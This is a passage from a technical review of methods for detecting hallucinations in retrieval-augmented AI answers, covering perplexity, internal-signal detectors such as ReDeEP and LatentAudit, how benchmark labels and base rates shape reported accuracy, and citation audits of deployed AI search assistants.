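If every token has a probability of 0.9, perplexity is 1.11. One token with a probability of 0.1 raises it to 1.38 in a ten-token answer but only to 1.16 in a fifty-token answer, so a single invented detail is harder to detect from perplexity in a long answer.

Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, tested perplexity with four open models. They made one unsupported change, such as a wrong date, to an otherwise faithful short answer, and matched altered and unaltered answers for length so that length could not reveal the errors. Perplexity's AUROC was between 81% and 91%. Semantic entropy did worse than the token-based scores in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset.

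Perplexity did much worse on real errors, with an average AUROC of 58.4% on 875 human-labelled answers from RAGTruth. Part of the drop may have come from using one model to score answers that another had written. *INTRYGUE* (2026) similarly reports that, on RAGTruth, scores based on the model's most uncertain token overlapped heavily between grounded and hallucinated answers.

What the score means also depends on the search. When Ansari and Agrahari gave the models only the top passage, AUROC fell to 28.5% and 20.0% in two of the combinations. Both are well below chance, so the unsupported answers tended to look more probable than the supported ones. In some cases the passage lacked the decisive fact and the model filled the gap fluently from its training. With two passages, AUROC rose to about 75% in both combinations. An insurer that relied on low perplexity could be most reassured when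 its search had failed, though these samples are small, and in the worse case only 7 of the 100 answers were supported.

### ReDeEP

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) try to distinguish between what a model takes from the passages and what it adds from training. They use the model's attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the one being written, and its feed-forward layers, which store much of what the model learned in training.

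For each answer token, the software finds the 10% of context tokens to which a head gives the most attention. It averages their hidden states, which are the vectors the model uses internally to represent tokens, and measures how similar the average is to the hidden state of the answer token. This is the context score. To get the knowledge score, the software compares the model's predictions for the next token before and after a feed-forward layer. A large change suggests that the layer has added a lot of stored knowledge. The software averages both scores over the answer and combines them:

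suspicion = α × knowledge scores − β × context scores,

where each term is a sum over the layers or heads most closely linked to errors, and α and β are weights. In the insurer's partly invented reply, "five working days" should have a high knowledge score and a low context score. A faster version works on chunks of text instead of tokens.

On RAGTruth, the faster version had an AUROC of 74.6% for Llama 2 7B, 82.4% for Llama 2 13B and 72.9% for Llama 3 8B. The improvement over comparing texts was sometimes small. For example, Ragas, with GPT-4o mini as its judge, scored 72.9% on the answers from Llama 2 7B.

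Attention alone would be a poor guide to whether an answer is supported. In 77.5% of the Llama 2 7B errors that Sun and colleagues examined, the model's heads had attended to the right part of the passages, but the model lost the information later. The study covers only questions whose passages are accurate and relevant, so it does not show how the method performs after a failed search.

### The internal reasoning graph

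In *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) trace each part of an answer back to the text that influenced it. As the model writes each token, their method works backwards through the layers and gives every earlier token a share of the credit for it. The method then splits the passages and the answer into fragments of roughly a sentence each, and keeps only the credit between content words such as nouns, verbs and negations. The strongest links between fragments form a graph.

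Unsupported fragments tend to draw more on the answer's own earlier words and less on the retrieved passages. A small classifier with 124 million parameters checks whether each fragment conflicts with the texts linked to it. The software flags the whole answer if the share of conflicting fragments exceeds a threshold, which the operator can set to zero for the strictest check.

Hu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.766 on RAGTruth answers from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.818 on those from a 13-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.735 and 0.759 for the best earlier method. The improvement may not be real, because their table probably mixes two different measures of recall. Their own recall appears to count the correct answers that the detector lets through, since loosening the threshold raised it to 100%. But the 89.47% recall they list for SelfCheckGPT on the 13-billion-parameter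 model's answers corresponds to 357 of the 399 unsupported answers in that set.

On Dolly, a second set of questions with supplied text, F1 was 0.822 for a small Qwen model and 0.897 for a larger one. GPT-4 labelled those answers by comparing them with reference answers, so a true claim could count as correct even if it was missing from the supplied text.

### LatentAudit

The simplest of these methods measures one distance. *LatentAudit* takes the eight most distinctive tokens of an answer and averages their hidden states from a layer in the middle or later part of the model. This gives one vector, a, for the answer. A separate embedding model converts the passages into another vector, d, and a linear formula fitted on 200 labelled examples puts both on the same scale. The software then computes

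distance = √((a − d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − d)),

where Σ is a matrix that describes how the vectors normally vary. The formula gives extra weight to differences in directions where little variation is normal. Answers whose distance exceeds a threshold, chosen on the same 200 examples, get a flag.

The main test used 2,000 examples from each of three question sets, half of them faithful. For the unfaithful half, the researchers replaced the retrieved context with text that contradicted it. With Llama 3 8B on biomedical questions, AUROC was 94.2%, close to the 94.8% of a GPT-4o judge. These results show that the distance responds when an answer and its passages clearly disagree. The test did not cover errors a model makes on its own when given the right passage, such as misreading a condition or adding "five working days" to a correct fee.

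A second test added passages from the wrong source and passages with key evidence removed. Missing evidence was the hardest to detect. On questions that need several Wikipedia articles, AUROC for telling missing-evidence cases from faithful ones was 82–86%, compared with about 99% for contradictions. The researchers again constructed the test cases instead of collecting real mistakes.

SAPLMA, an older classifier trained on hidden states, scored 88.2% in the main LatentAudit test with Llama 3 8B, but 70.9% when Sun and colleagues tried it on RAGTruth answers from a chat version of the same model. The gap may partly reflect differences in the tests' questions and training examples, but LatentAudit's own score could easily fall on real errors too.

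### Cost, access and refitting

The times and prices in the table come from *LatentAudit*, with a GPT-4o judge included for comparison.

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Text only | Ten more answers and 18 to 90 entailment checks |
| SelfCheckGPT | Text only | Ten more answers; 28.5 seconds and $0.45 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | Almost nothing if the interface returns the probabilities |
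| ReDeEP | Attention, hidden states and layer outputs | A calculation on the model's own signals, with no judge to call |
| Internal reasoning graph | Full access, including gradients | A backward pass through the model for every token, then a small classifier |
| LatentAudit | Hidden states | 0.77 milliseconds and $0.0006 |
| GPT-4o judge | Text only | 5.3 seconds and $0.15 |

The prices are more useful for ranking the methods than for budgeting. For example, Yu and colleagues ran their whole claim-checking pipeline on the smaller GPT-4o mini for about one cent per answer.

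An insurer that rents its model through a commercial interface usually gets text and sometimes token probabilities, but not attention or hidden states. It therefore can't use the three methods that need those internal signals, including the one that takes the least computation. LatentAudit suggests running a small open model alongside the commercial one and reading its signals instead, but does not test this. Ansari and Agrahari's weak RAGTruth results, which came from one model scoring another's answers, are a reason for caution.

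Even with full access, the operator has to refit the detector when the model changes. For RAGTruth, Sun and colleagues used three attention heads, four layers and a weight β of 0.6 with Llama 2 7B, but nine heads, three layers and a β of 1.8 with Llama 2 13B. A change of subject can also matter. When LatentAudit was calibrated on Wikipedia questions and applied to biomedical ones, its AUROC was 90.2% instead of 94.2%. An insurer that replaces its model would therefore need newly labelled answers before it could trust the old threshold. If its supplier updates the model without notice, the insurer may not know that the threshold has stopped working.

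## How accurate the detectors are

A detector's published accuracy depends heavily on the test set used to measure it. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of detector for two test sets. It reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, which contains errors that a language model was instructed to write, and 0.663 on a set of errors that models made without being told to.

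### The main test sets

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 17,790 answers from models released in 2023. Two people labeled the unsupported text in each answer. The models answered everyday questions from web passages, summarized news, and described businesses from structured data. The best detector at the time, a Llama 2 13B model trained on part of the set, had an F1 of 0.787 for flagging answers with unsupported text and 0.527 for marking the unsupported characters. Researchers still rely on the set because, according to *CORTEX* (2026), no other public retrieval benchmark has human labels detailed enough to score a detector token by token.

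For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) chose passages with summaries that popular detectors had disagreed about, then had people label 660 summaries of those passages by ten models. The best detector had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. Because the summaries were hard by design, this result is a poor guide to a detector's accuracy on everyday answers.

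Chen and colleagues built a new dataset, TRIVIA+, because the passages in earlier retrieval datasets were short. It has 3,224 answers from Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a large commercial model that they could not name for legal reasons. The passages average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. To collect enough errors, the researchers kept only questions on which the commercial model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. Two to six people labelled each sentence, and an answer counted as unsupported if any of its sentences was unsupported. By this rule, 35% of the answers were unsupported.

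The best of the six detectors was Claude 3.5 Sonnet used as a judge with a plain prompt, which had an F1 of 0.694. Neither adding examples of the judge's past mistakes to the prompt nor using an automatic prompt optimizer raised the score. All six detectors did worse on long passages. The judge's F1 was 0.722 for passages of 1,000 to 5,000 characters but 0.621 for longer ones, and the trained detector's fell from 0.702 to 0.504. ReDeEP, which uses the model's internal signals, could not process 14% to 22% of the answers because their passages were too long.

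*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using new answers from four Llama and Qwen models. GPT-4o mini labelled each answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and the researchers excluded the abstentions. On the retrieval part, which reuses RAGTruth's prompts, the highest AUROC was 83.7%, for MIND, a classifier that uses hidden states, on answers from Qwen3 14B. The 16 detectors rely on resampling, the model's stated confidence, token probabilities or internal signals. None compares the answer with the retrieved passages, so the benchmark doesn't test judges or claim pipelines.

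The table gives the best score in each set's original paper.

| Test set | Contents | Source of labels | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 17,790 answers, summaries and descriptions | People | F1 0.787 |
| FaithBench | 660 summaries of passages that split the detectors | People | Balanced accuracy 58% |
| TRIVIA+ | 3,224 answers, some from very long passages | People | F1 0.694 |
| OpenHalDet, retrieval part | New answers to RAGTruth's prompts | GPT-4o mini | AUROC 83.7% |

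The judges in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may well do better.

### How the share of errors changes the score

F1 rises when errors are common, even if the detector stays the same. Suppose a program flags every answer without reading any. Its sensitivity is 1 and its precision is b, the share of answers that are unsupported, so

F1 = 2b ÷ (1 + b).

That gives 0.67 on a set where half the answers are unsupported, 0.52 on TRIVIA+, and 0.18 for an assistant with an error rate of 10%.

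The best judge on TRIVIA+ had a sensitivity of 82%, and its published precision implies a specificity of about 71%. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 answers from the insurer's assistant were unsupported, the judge would wrongly flag about 260 of the 900 supported answers. Its F1 would be 0.37, about half the published figure.

*HalluScan* (2026) shows the same effect across subjects. The researchers chose a flagging threshold on one subject and applied it to another. When most answers in both subjects were wrong, F1 was 0.82 to 0.85. On commonsense questions, where 2.5% of answers were wrong, it was 0.06. Flagging every answer would have scored 0.05 on those questions and 0.96 on the science questions, where 93% of answers were wrong, so these scores mostly reflect how common the errors were.

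Few operators publish the error rates of live assistants. In *K-FinHallu* (2026), human assessors found some fault with 960 of 2,265 answers from a Korean financial assistant. Experts examined 434 of the 960 and confirmed 224 hallucinations, which suggests a hallucination rate of about 22% across all 2,265 answers. In RAGTruth, annotators marked an error in 43% of the answers.

### Natural, induced and synthetic errors

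Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that a score describes a detector and a test set together. They write the score of detector d on benchmark B as

S(d; B) = E[μ(Π(d(x, y, E)), ℓ)],

where x is the question, y the answer, E the evidence and ℓ the label. Π converts the detector's output into the form the benchmark needs, for example by applying a threshold, and μ is the scoring rule. The outer E[ ] averages over the benchmark's examples. Changing the examples, the labels, the conversion or the scoring rule can change the score of an unaltered detector.

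Researchers divide test sets by where the errors come from. Natural errors occur while a model does its normal task, as in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+. Induced errors occur when researchers make mistakes more likely, for instance by withholding the passage needed to answer a question. People or programs write synthetic errors into the text, as in HaluEval.

Synthetic errors can leave clues unrelated to whether the answer is supported. In *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026), a program that only compares the wording of HaluEval's correct and hallucinated answers reached an AUROC of 98%. The paper's own detector, DRIFT, which uses hidden states, had an AUROC of 96% on HaluEval's ready-made answers but 62% when the model wrote its own answers to the same questions.

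Planted errors are still useful for testing a specific weakness. The insurer could change £35 to £45 in a hundred correct replies and count how many the detector flags. A detector that missed most of them would be unsuitable for checking fees, but even one that caught them all might miss the errors the insurer's assistant actually makes.

Detectors can also score well on natural errors by using shortcuts. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) points out that error rates in RAGTruth differ sharply between tasks. People marked errors in 68.6% of the business descriptions but only 29.1% of the answers to questions. A program that flagged all the business descriptions and only those would catch 56% of the unsupported texts, with a precision of 69%, without checking any facts. Results for question answering alone are therefore more useful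 to the insurer than RAGTruth's overall scores. The Llama 2 detector's F1 on those answers was 0.682, compared with 0.787 overall.

### What the labels distinguish

Some test sets count every unsupported statement as an error, while others allow harmless additions. FaithBench has separate labels for "benign" additions, which are unsupported but acceptable to a reader, and "questionable" cases, where people may reasonably disagree. The insurer's phone line, which is real but not mentioned in the source, would probably count as benign. Model rankings can change depending on which labels count as errors. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest error rate of the ten models when only "unwanted" errors counted, but came joint seventh when questionable and benign ones were included.

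Detectors' scores change as well. GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 56.3% in the original FaithBench study, which counted questionable cases as errors and benign ones as correct. It scored 62.5% with a similar prompt in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025), which excluded both groups. An insurer that wants to catch the phone line should look for scores on a set that labels such additions as errors.

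### Which unit is scored

A detector can judge a whole answer, a claim or a stretch of text. Scores for stretches of text depend on where the annotators drew the boundaries. Suppose an annotator marks "five working days" in the insurer's partly invented reply, and a detector marks "refund arrives in five working days". The detector scores 0 if the boundaries must match exactly and 1 if it only has to find the right sentence. Character F1, which measures the overlap, gives 0.65. In a similar example by Belikova and Rykov, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference marks characters, words, entities or sentences.

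One experiment measured the effect of boundaries using Mu-SHROOM, a test set that keeps each annotator's marks separate. The English part has 154 examples and 1,665 sets of marks, or about 11 per example. The experiment treated each annotator's marks in turn as a detector's output and scored them against the other annotators' marks. The reference was either the characters that a majority of the others had marked or those that at least one of them had marked (the union).

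| Scoring rule | Against the majority | Against the union |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-span F1 (identical boundaries) | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| Character F1 (overlap) | 0.653 | 0.568 |
| Span Coverage F1 (prediction lies inside the reference) | 0.410 | 0.750 |

The union usually covers more text, so a person's marks rarely match its boundaries but often fall inside it. Belikova and Rykov propose the third rule for cases where a shorter mark within the annotated region is good enough. Marking a single character inside each annotated region scores a perfect 1.000 under this rule, so they recommend reporting it together with an overlap score.

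A careful human annotator scored only 0.653 on character F1 against the majority of the other annotators. If a detector scores well below 1 against human marks, the gap may therefore partly reflect annotators' disagreement about where the marked text starts and ends.

### Human disagreement and wrong labels

People also disagree about whether an answer contains an error. RAGTruth's two annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole answers and 78.8% of marked spans. Bao and colleagues measured agreement on FaithBench with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.679 when annotators only had to separate unwanted errors from supported or benign text, and 0.58 when "questionable" was a third option. Both alpha values reflect agreement after the annotators had discussed their differences. In the first round, when they worked alone, agreement was sometimes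 as low as 0, although most were specialists in the field.

Wrong labels limit the accuracy that a test can measure. If a share e of the labels is wrong, and the mistakes are unrelated to the detector's, a detector with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

After training, individual annotators for TRIVIA+ were right about 77% of the time, and 89% of the time when two of them agreed. If 11% of a test set's labels were wrong, a perfect detector would score 89%, and one that was right 90% of the time would score 81%. Chen and colleagues collected extra votes to reduce the number of wrong labels.

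Other test sets contain many wrong labels. When Yu and colleagues relabelled their larger RAGTruth set, they changed the marks on 1,546 of its 2,675 answers. Of these, 676 originally had no marked error but gained at least one, so the original labels would have counted a correct flag on any of them as a false alarm. Generalizations that went further than the passages were the most common addition, at 39% of the new marks.

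*Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found fewer problems in a collection of 1,749 fact-checking examples, of which 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. After the researchers corrected the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's F1 rose from 76.0% to 86.0%, and other models gained similar amounts. Part of the rise comes from removing the hardest examples.

Labels made by a language model can inflate scores. Chen and colleagues replaced the human labels in their test with verdicts from their plain Claude prompt, which were 74.9% accurate. Against these labels, the same judge with a few examples added to its prompt had an F1 of 0.929, compared with 0.692 against human labels. The two versions made many of the same mistakes, and the test counted those as correct. Random label errors instead lowered the judge's F1 to 0.613.

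Tests on newer models often depend on labels produced by a language model, because human annotation is expensive. *LEMON* (2026) extends RAGTruth to three newer models, with Qwen2.5 32B marking the errors. When the researchers checked a sample, most of Qwen's labeling mistakes were false alarms. Two of the three newer models also belong to the Qwen family, so the labels may be biased in their favor.

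### Scoring by word overlap

Many studies of resampling and token probabilities have used labels that take even less work to produce. They compare each answer with a reference answer using ROUGE-L, a measure of shared words, and count the answer as wrong if the score is below 0.3. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. It then calculates the share of each text's words that belong to this sequence and combines the two shares as F1 combines precision and sensitivity.

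If the reference is "£35" and the assistant replies "After the first 14 days, cancelling costs £35", one of the reply's eight words matches. The score is 2 × 0.125 × 1 ÷ 1.125, or 0.22, so the correct answer counts as wrong. If the reference is "The fee is £45" and the reply is "The fee is £35", three of the four words match. The score is 0.75, so the wrong answer counts as right.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how much the choice of correctness labels affects a detector's measured accuracy, using questions without passages. On Mistral 7B's answers to a set of Google questions, perplexity's AUROC fell from 85.2% with ROUGE-L labels to 58.4% with labels from GPT-4o mini, which agreed much better with human annotators. Semantic entropy fell less, from 83.6% to 72.9%. The likely reason is that long answers get low overlap scores under ROUGE-L, so any detector that responds to length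 looks accurate. Simple measures of answer length matched or beat semantic entropy in some of the tests.

The effect was not universal, as perplexity's average AUROC over three datasets barely changed for Llama 3.1 8B, from 71.5% to 72.5%. Operators should still check how the researchers decided which answers were wrong when a sampling or probability method has a high score.

### New subjects and newer models

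Detectors that read internal signals transfer badly between models. *CHORD* (2026) trained three such detectors on answers from one of three 8-billion-parameter models and tested them on the other two, where their accuracy fell to nearly random. Retraining a detector for each model does not always fix this. Li and colleagues trained PRISM, which reads hidden states, separately for each model, but its AUROC was 80.2% on retrieval answers from Llama 3.1 8B and only 60.3% on those from Qwen3 8B.

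A change of subject or test set can reduce accuracy just as much. When Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on HaluBench, a collection of questions from several fields, its AUROC was 80.4% on HaluBench but 52.2% on RAGTruth. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) likewise found that detectors trained on one subject did not work on others, and warns against relying on a single detector for every application.

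Even results on the same test set can disagree. SAPLMA's AUROC on RAGTruth was 70.9% in the study by Sun and colleagues, 46% in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's, and 78.0% on Llama 3.1 8B's answers in OpenHalDet. Among other differences in setup, Hussain and Kantarcioglu used RAGTruth's existing labels for older models' answers but read signals from Llama 3.3 70B, while in OpenHalDet the detector read signals from the same model that wrote the answers. If that explains the gap, SAPLMA may work only when it reads signals from the model that wrote the answer.

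Detectors that compare texts do not depend on one model's internal signals, and their scores can be steadier. Tamber and colleagues ran the same detectors on four sets of summaries. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck had a balanced accuracy of 79.9%, 79.4% and 78.8% on three sets, but 55.7% on the fourth, FaithBench. The summaries in FaithBench come from newer models, but the cases are also harder, so the newer models may not be the reason for the drop.

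Judges were considerably more accurate when shown human-labelled examples based on the same source text. Tamber and colleagues showed a judge nine labelled summaries of a FaithBench article before asking about the tenth. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy reached 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best method without examples. The insurer could label several answers to each of its most common questions and use them in the same way, but this would not help with new questions.

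### Whether a flawed detector can still rank systems

An operator may not need an accurate verdict on every answer. To choose between two models, or to notice that last week's update went badly, it only needs the flag rate to rise when the error rate rises. If e is the true error rate,

flag rate = sensitivity × e + (1 − specificity) × (1 − e).

If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both systems, subtracting one flag rate from the other gives

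difference in flag rates = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × difference in error rates.

Any detector better than guessing therefore ranks the two systems correctly, given enough answers, but it understates the gap between their error rates. With the TRIVIA+ judge's sensitivity of 82% and specificity of 71%, the measured gap is 0.53 times the true gap. If the insurer's error rate doubled from 10% to 20%, its flag rate would rise from about 34% to 40%.

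There is good evidence that ranking models by a detector's flags can work. Vectara, whose staff led the FaithBench study, publishes a leaderboard that does this with its own detector. Vectara's detectors had balanced accuracies of only 49% to 56% on FaithBench's summaries. Yet the leaderboard put the ten models in nearly the same order as the human labels did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 when only unwanted errors count. The models differed widely, with error rates from 39% to 74%, and most of the disagreements in order were between closely ranked models. The leaderboard also used a wider set of summaries, many of them easier.

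Niu and colleagues used their detector to choose between two models' answers to the same prompt. Picking the answer with fewer flagged spans cut the share of answers with errors from 52.4% to 41.1% for a pair of weaker models, and from 9.8% to 5.6% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Detectors can keep roughly the same ranking even when some labels are wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, cleaning the data raised scores by about ten points, but none of the seven models listed moved more than one place.

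The argument fails when the detector's errors differ between the two systems. Suppose the insurer switches to a model that writes longer answers, and specificity falls from 71% to 65% because each answer has more claims that the judge can wrongly reject. With the true error rate still at 10%, the flag rate would rise from 34% to 40%, the same increase that a doubling of errors would cause. Longer passages or a judge from the same family as one of the models could cause a similar shift. *The Illusion of Progress* shows how this can change a ranking of detectors. Overlap scoring penalized long answers, and for Mistral 7B the detectors' scores under the two kinds of label correlated at only 0.55.

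Flag rates are most trustworthy for comparing versions when the versions use the same model, retrieve similar passages and give answers of similar length, and when the difference in flag rate is large. Before comparing versions that differ in model, passages or answer length, the insurer should hand-label some flagged and some unflagged answers from each to check whether the detector makes the same kinds of mistakes on both.

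## Auditing citations in deployed assistants

Many assistants add citations so that readers can check their answers. A citation audit measures how often the cited sources support what an answer states. Outsiders can audit any public assistant because they need only the answer and the pages it cites, not the passages in the assistant's prompt. An answer can pass a faithfulness check and still fail an audit, for example if the insurer's assistant takes the £35 fee from the cancellation page but links to the travel page.

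### How an audit works

The auditor first draws a sample of questions, preferably ones that users have asked, and puts each to the assistant several times because the sources vary between runs. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of research on AI search, describes a 45-day study of four search engines. When the researchers repeated a question, even on the same day, only about 34% to 42% of the combined sources from two answers appeared in both. The auditor should also keep answers that cite nothing. In one part of that study, ChatGPT did not search the web in 57.8% of runs, so an audit limited to answers with citations could have left out more than half of its answers.

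The auditor next saves each answer with a copy of every page it cites, before the pages change, and then lists the answer's claims. Software can list them, but it misses some. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, audited the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. They checked the claims that their software had extracted from 100 summaries and found that only 24 of 1,379 were faulty, but the software had missed another 273, about a sixth of the total.

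For each citation, the auditor asks four questions in this order:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Can a reader open it?
3. Does it support the claim?
4. Is it a sound source?

Checking in this order saves work, since nobody can check a claim against a page that doesn't exist or won't open. The results of these checks also help the operator find the fault. The insurer can fix a broken link by updating its search index, but a working link to the wrong policy means the assistant is selecting the wrong pages.

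### Citation recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, defined the two standard measures:

citation recall = claims that their own citations fully support ÷ all claims

citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

Suppose the insurer's assistant gives a customer an answer with five claims and six citations.

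| Claim | Pages cited | Citations that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling after 14 days costs £35 | Cancellation page | 1 of 1 |
| Cancelling within 14 days is free | Cancellation page, travel page | 1 of 2 |
| You can cancel by phone | Contact page, help page | 2 of 2 |
| Your refund arrives in five working days | Payments page | 0 of 1 |
| You get no refund if you have made an insurance claim | None | None |

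The first three claims have full support, so recall is 3/5, or 60%. Four of the six citations support their claim, so precision is 4/6, or 67%. The last claim is correct and appears on the cancellation page, but it lowers recall because the answer gives the customer no link to check.

Precision and recall can each be misleading alone. An answer that cited every page on the web for each claim would have high recall and very low precision. An answer that made ten claims and gave one good citation, for only one of them, would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 10%.

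Liu and colleagues treat each sentence as one claim and require a citation for every statement about the world, even obvious ones such as "The Pope is Catholic". Questions to the user and remarks about the assistant need none. If two sources each support one half of a sentence, such as "Cycling improves heart health and lowers cholesterol", both citations count toward precision. A partial source does not count if another citation supports the whole sentence.

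### References that do not exist

An insurer can test whether a cited page exists by comparing the link with a list of its own pages. Scholarly references are harder to check, because no database lists everything ever published. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, built an automated check and ran it on 111 million references in 2.5 million papers.

Their software takes the title from each reference and looks for a close match in an index built from two large databases. This search finds 95.1% of the references. A language model then removes entries that are probably not academic works, leaving 2.33% unmatched. A second attempt at reading the titles reduces this to 1.54%, and the software looks up the rest on Google Scholar.

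Some real references still have no match, so Zhao and colleagues don't treat every unmatched reference as a fabrication. They estimate the total by comparison with earlier years:

fabricated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models were in wide use.

The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. By August 2025, the estimated fabricated share was between 0.21% and 0.39% in three of the four collections and 1.91% in the fourth, which holds working papers in social science, law and the humanities. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

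These figures describe papers and may not carry over to assistants. Many researchers did not use a language model to find references, and those who did could remove the bad ones. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which language models fabricated between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references they produced. The check also looks only at titles, so it passes real papers that are irrelevant to the claim. An assistant has no results from before language models to subtract as a baseline, but an auditor could instead run the checker on references known to be real and count how many it fails to find.

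An existence check can badly overstate the number of fabricated citations, because errors in reading PDF files can look just like fabrication. If the software loses a space, a genuine identifier may look invented, and a fragment of a table can look like a reference to a work that nobody can find. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. The researchers later repeated the audit and corrected the result because of such errors. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), people checked every suspicious reference against the original PDF and the web to avoid this problem. Its title gives the number of affected papers as 300, out of 17,842 in computational linguistics.

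### Links that fail and pages that change

Automated audits often can't read a sizeable share of the cited pages. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an audit of AI search and research tools, got an error for about 15% of links. According to Martinez, *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026), an audit of AI-written sources, had no text for 27.1% of links because the pages were inaccessible, had disappeared or were not text.

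A failed download does not prove that a link is dead. The page may block software but open for a reader, or it may open only for subscribers. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues excluded pages that failed to download from their calculations. They assumed that users probably couldn't open these pages either, but that may be wrong for pages that block only software. Xu and colleagues retried failed downloads in an ordinary browser window and missed less than 1% of the pages they tried to collect. However, they did not try to collect pages from social media and video sites, which accounted for 14.2% of the references.

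The way an auditor treats missing pages can change the result considerably. Suppose an assistant gives 100 citations, 15 of the cited pages fail to open, and 60 of the other 85 support their claims. Precision is 71% if the auditor leaves out the missing pages and 60% if the auditor counts them as failures. It would be 75% if all 15 missing pages supported their claims. Xu and colleagues report a similar range. They found 11.0% of claims unsupported, but many of these were in overviews that also cited a social media or video page. The rate would be about 5.3% if those pages supported every such claim.

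Paywalls cause a smaller problem in the same audit. For 262 pages, the software could read only the headline and opening paragraphs, so it may have marked a claim as unsupported when the evidence was further down.

Pages can also change between the answer and the audit. In Xu and colleagues' climate category, which consisted largely of weather questions, only 48.2% of claims matched the cited pages. The software often saved those pages hours or days after Google wrote the overview, and by then the temperatures and forecasts had changed. The insurer would have the same problem if it raised its fee on Monday and audited last week's answers on Tuesday. Because it controls its own pages, it can avoid this by storing the version of each page that the assistant cited.

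### What the audits found

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 questions to each of four AI search engines in early 2023, and 34 trained annotators judged the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the statements in the answers (recall), and 74.5% of citations supported the statement they were attached to (precision). YouChat had a recall of 11.1%, while the other three engines averaged 65%. Recall was higher for Google queries with a short factual answer (63.4%) than for essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam (44.3%).

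Accurate citations did not make answers more useful. Bing Chat had the highest citation precision, 89.5%, but the lowest helpfulness ratings. It often copied its sources closely, which made the citations accurate even when the text was irrelevant. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it gave well-cited statements about biological evolution.

In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested nine configurations of newer AI search and research tools on 303 questions. Just over half of the questions were about debates such as the future of fossil fuels, and the rest came from experts in various fields. A language model judged about 80,000 pairs of statements and sources. They report a range of 40% to 80% for citation accuracy, the same measure as precision, but their detailed results include a lower figure of 31.4% for GPT-5's web search, compared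 with 79.1% for GPT-5's deep research mode.

Some of the results are hard to reconcile. For Perplexity's deep research mode, 58.0% of citations were accurate, yet 97.5% of relevant statements had no support in any listed source. Both figures could be right only if almost all the accurate citations were attached to statements the judge considered irrelevant to the question. The rates are also rough, because the judge's verdicts correlated at just 0.62 with human verdicts on 100 checks.

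For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists evaluated 2,709 answers to news questions. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Of the answers evaluated, 31% had significant sourcing problems, such as a citation that did not support the answer or no sources at all. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity.

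In one case, Gemini attributed claims about Elon Musk to a Radio France program but linked to a video from The Telegraph that contained none of them. The program was satire, so even a correct link would have led to an unsuitable source. The assistants were prompted to use the broadcaster's material where possible, which may have caused some errors that would not occur in ordinary use.

DW, one of the participants, reports in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that the broadcasters were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. There may not have been a new round by July 2026, because Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures that month.

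Xu and colleagues' audit of Google's overviews is much larger. They ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in spring 2026, and 7,583 of them produced an overview. A language model checked 98,020 claims from these overviews against the cited pages. The pages didn't mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with each other about 1.4%. In one contradiction, an overview said Artemis II orbits the Moon, but the cited page said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Together, the three kinds of failure affected 11.0% of the claims, and only 41.9% of the overviews had support for every claim.

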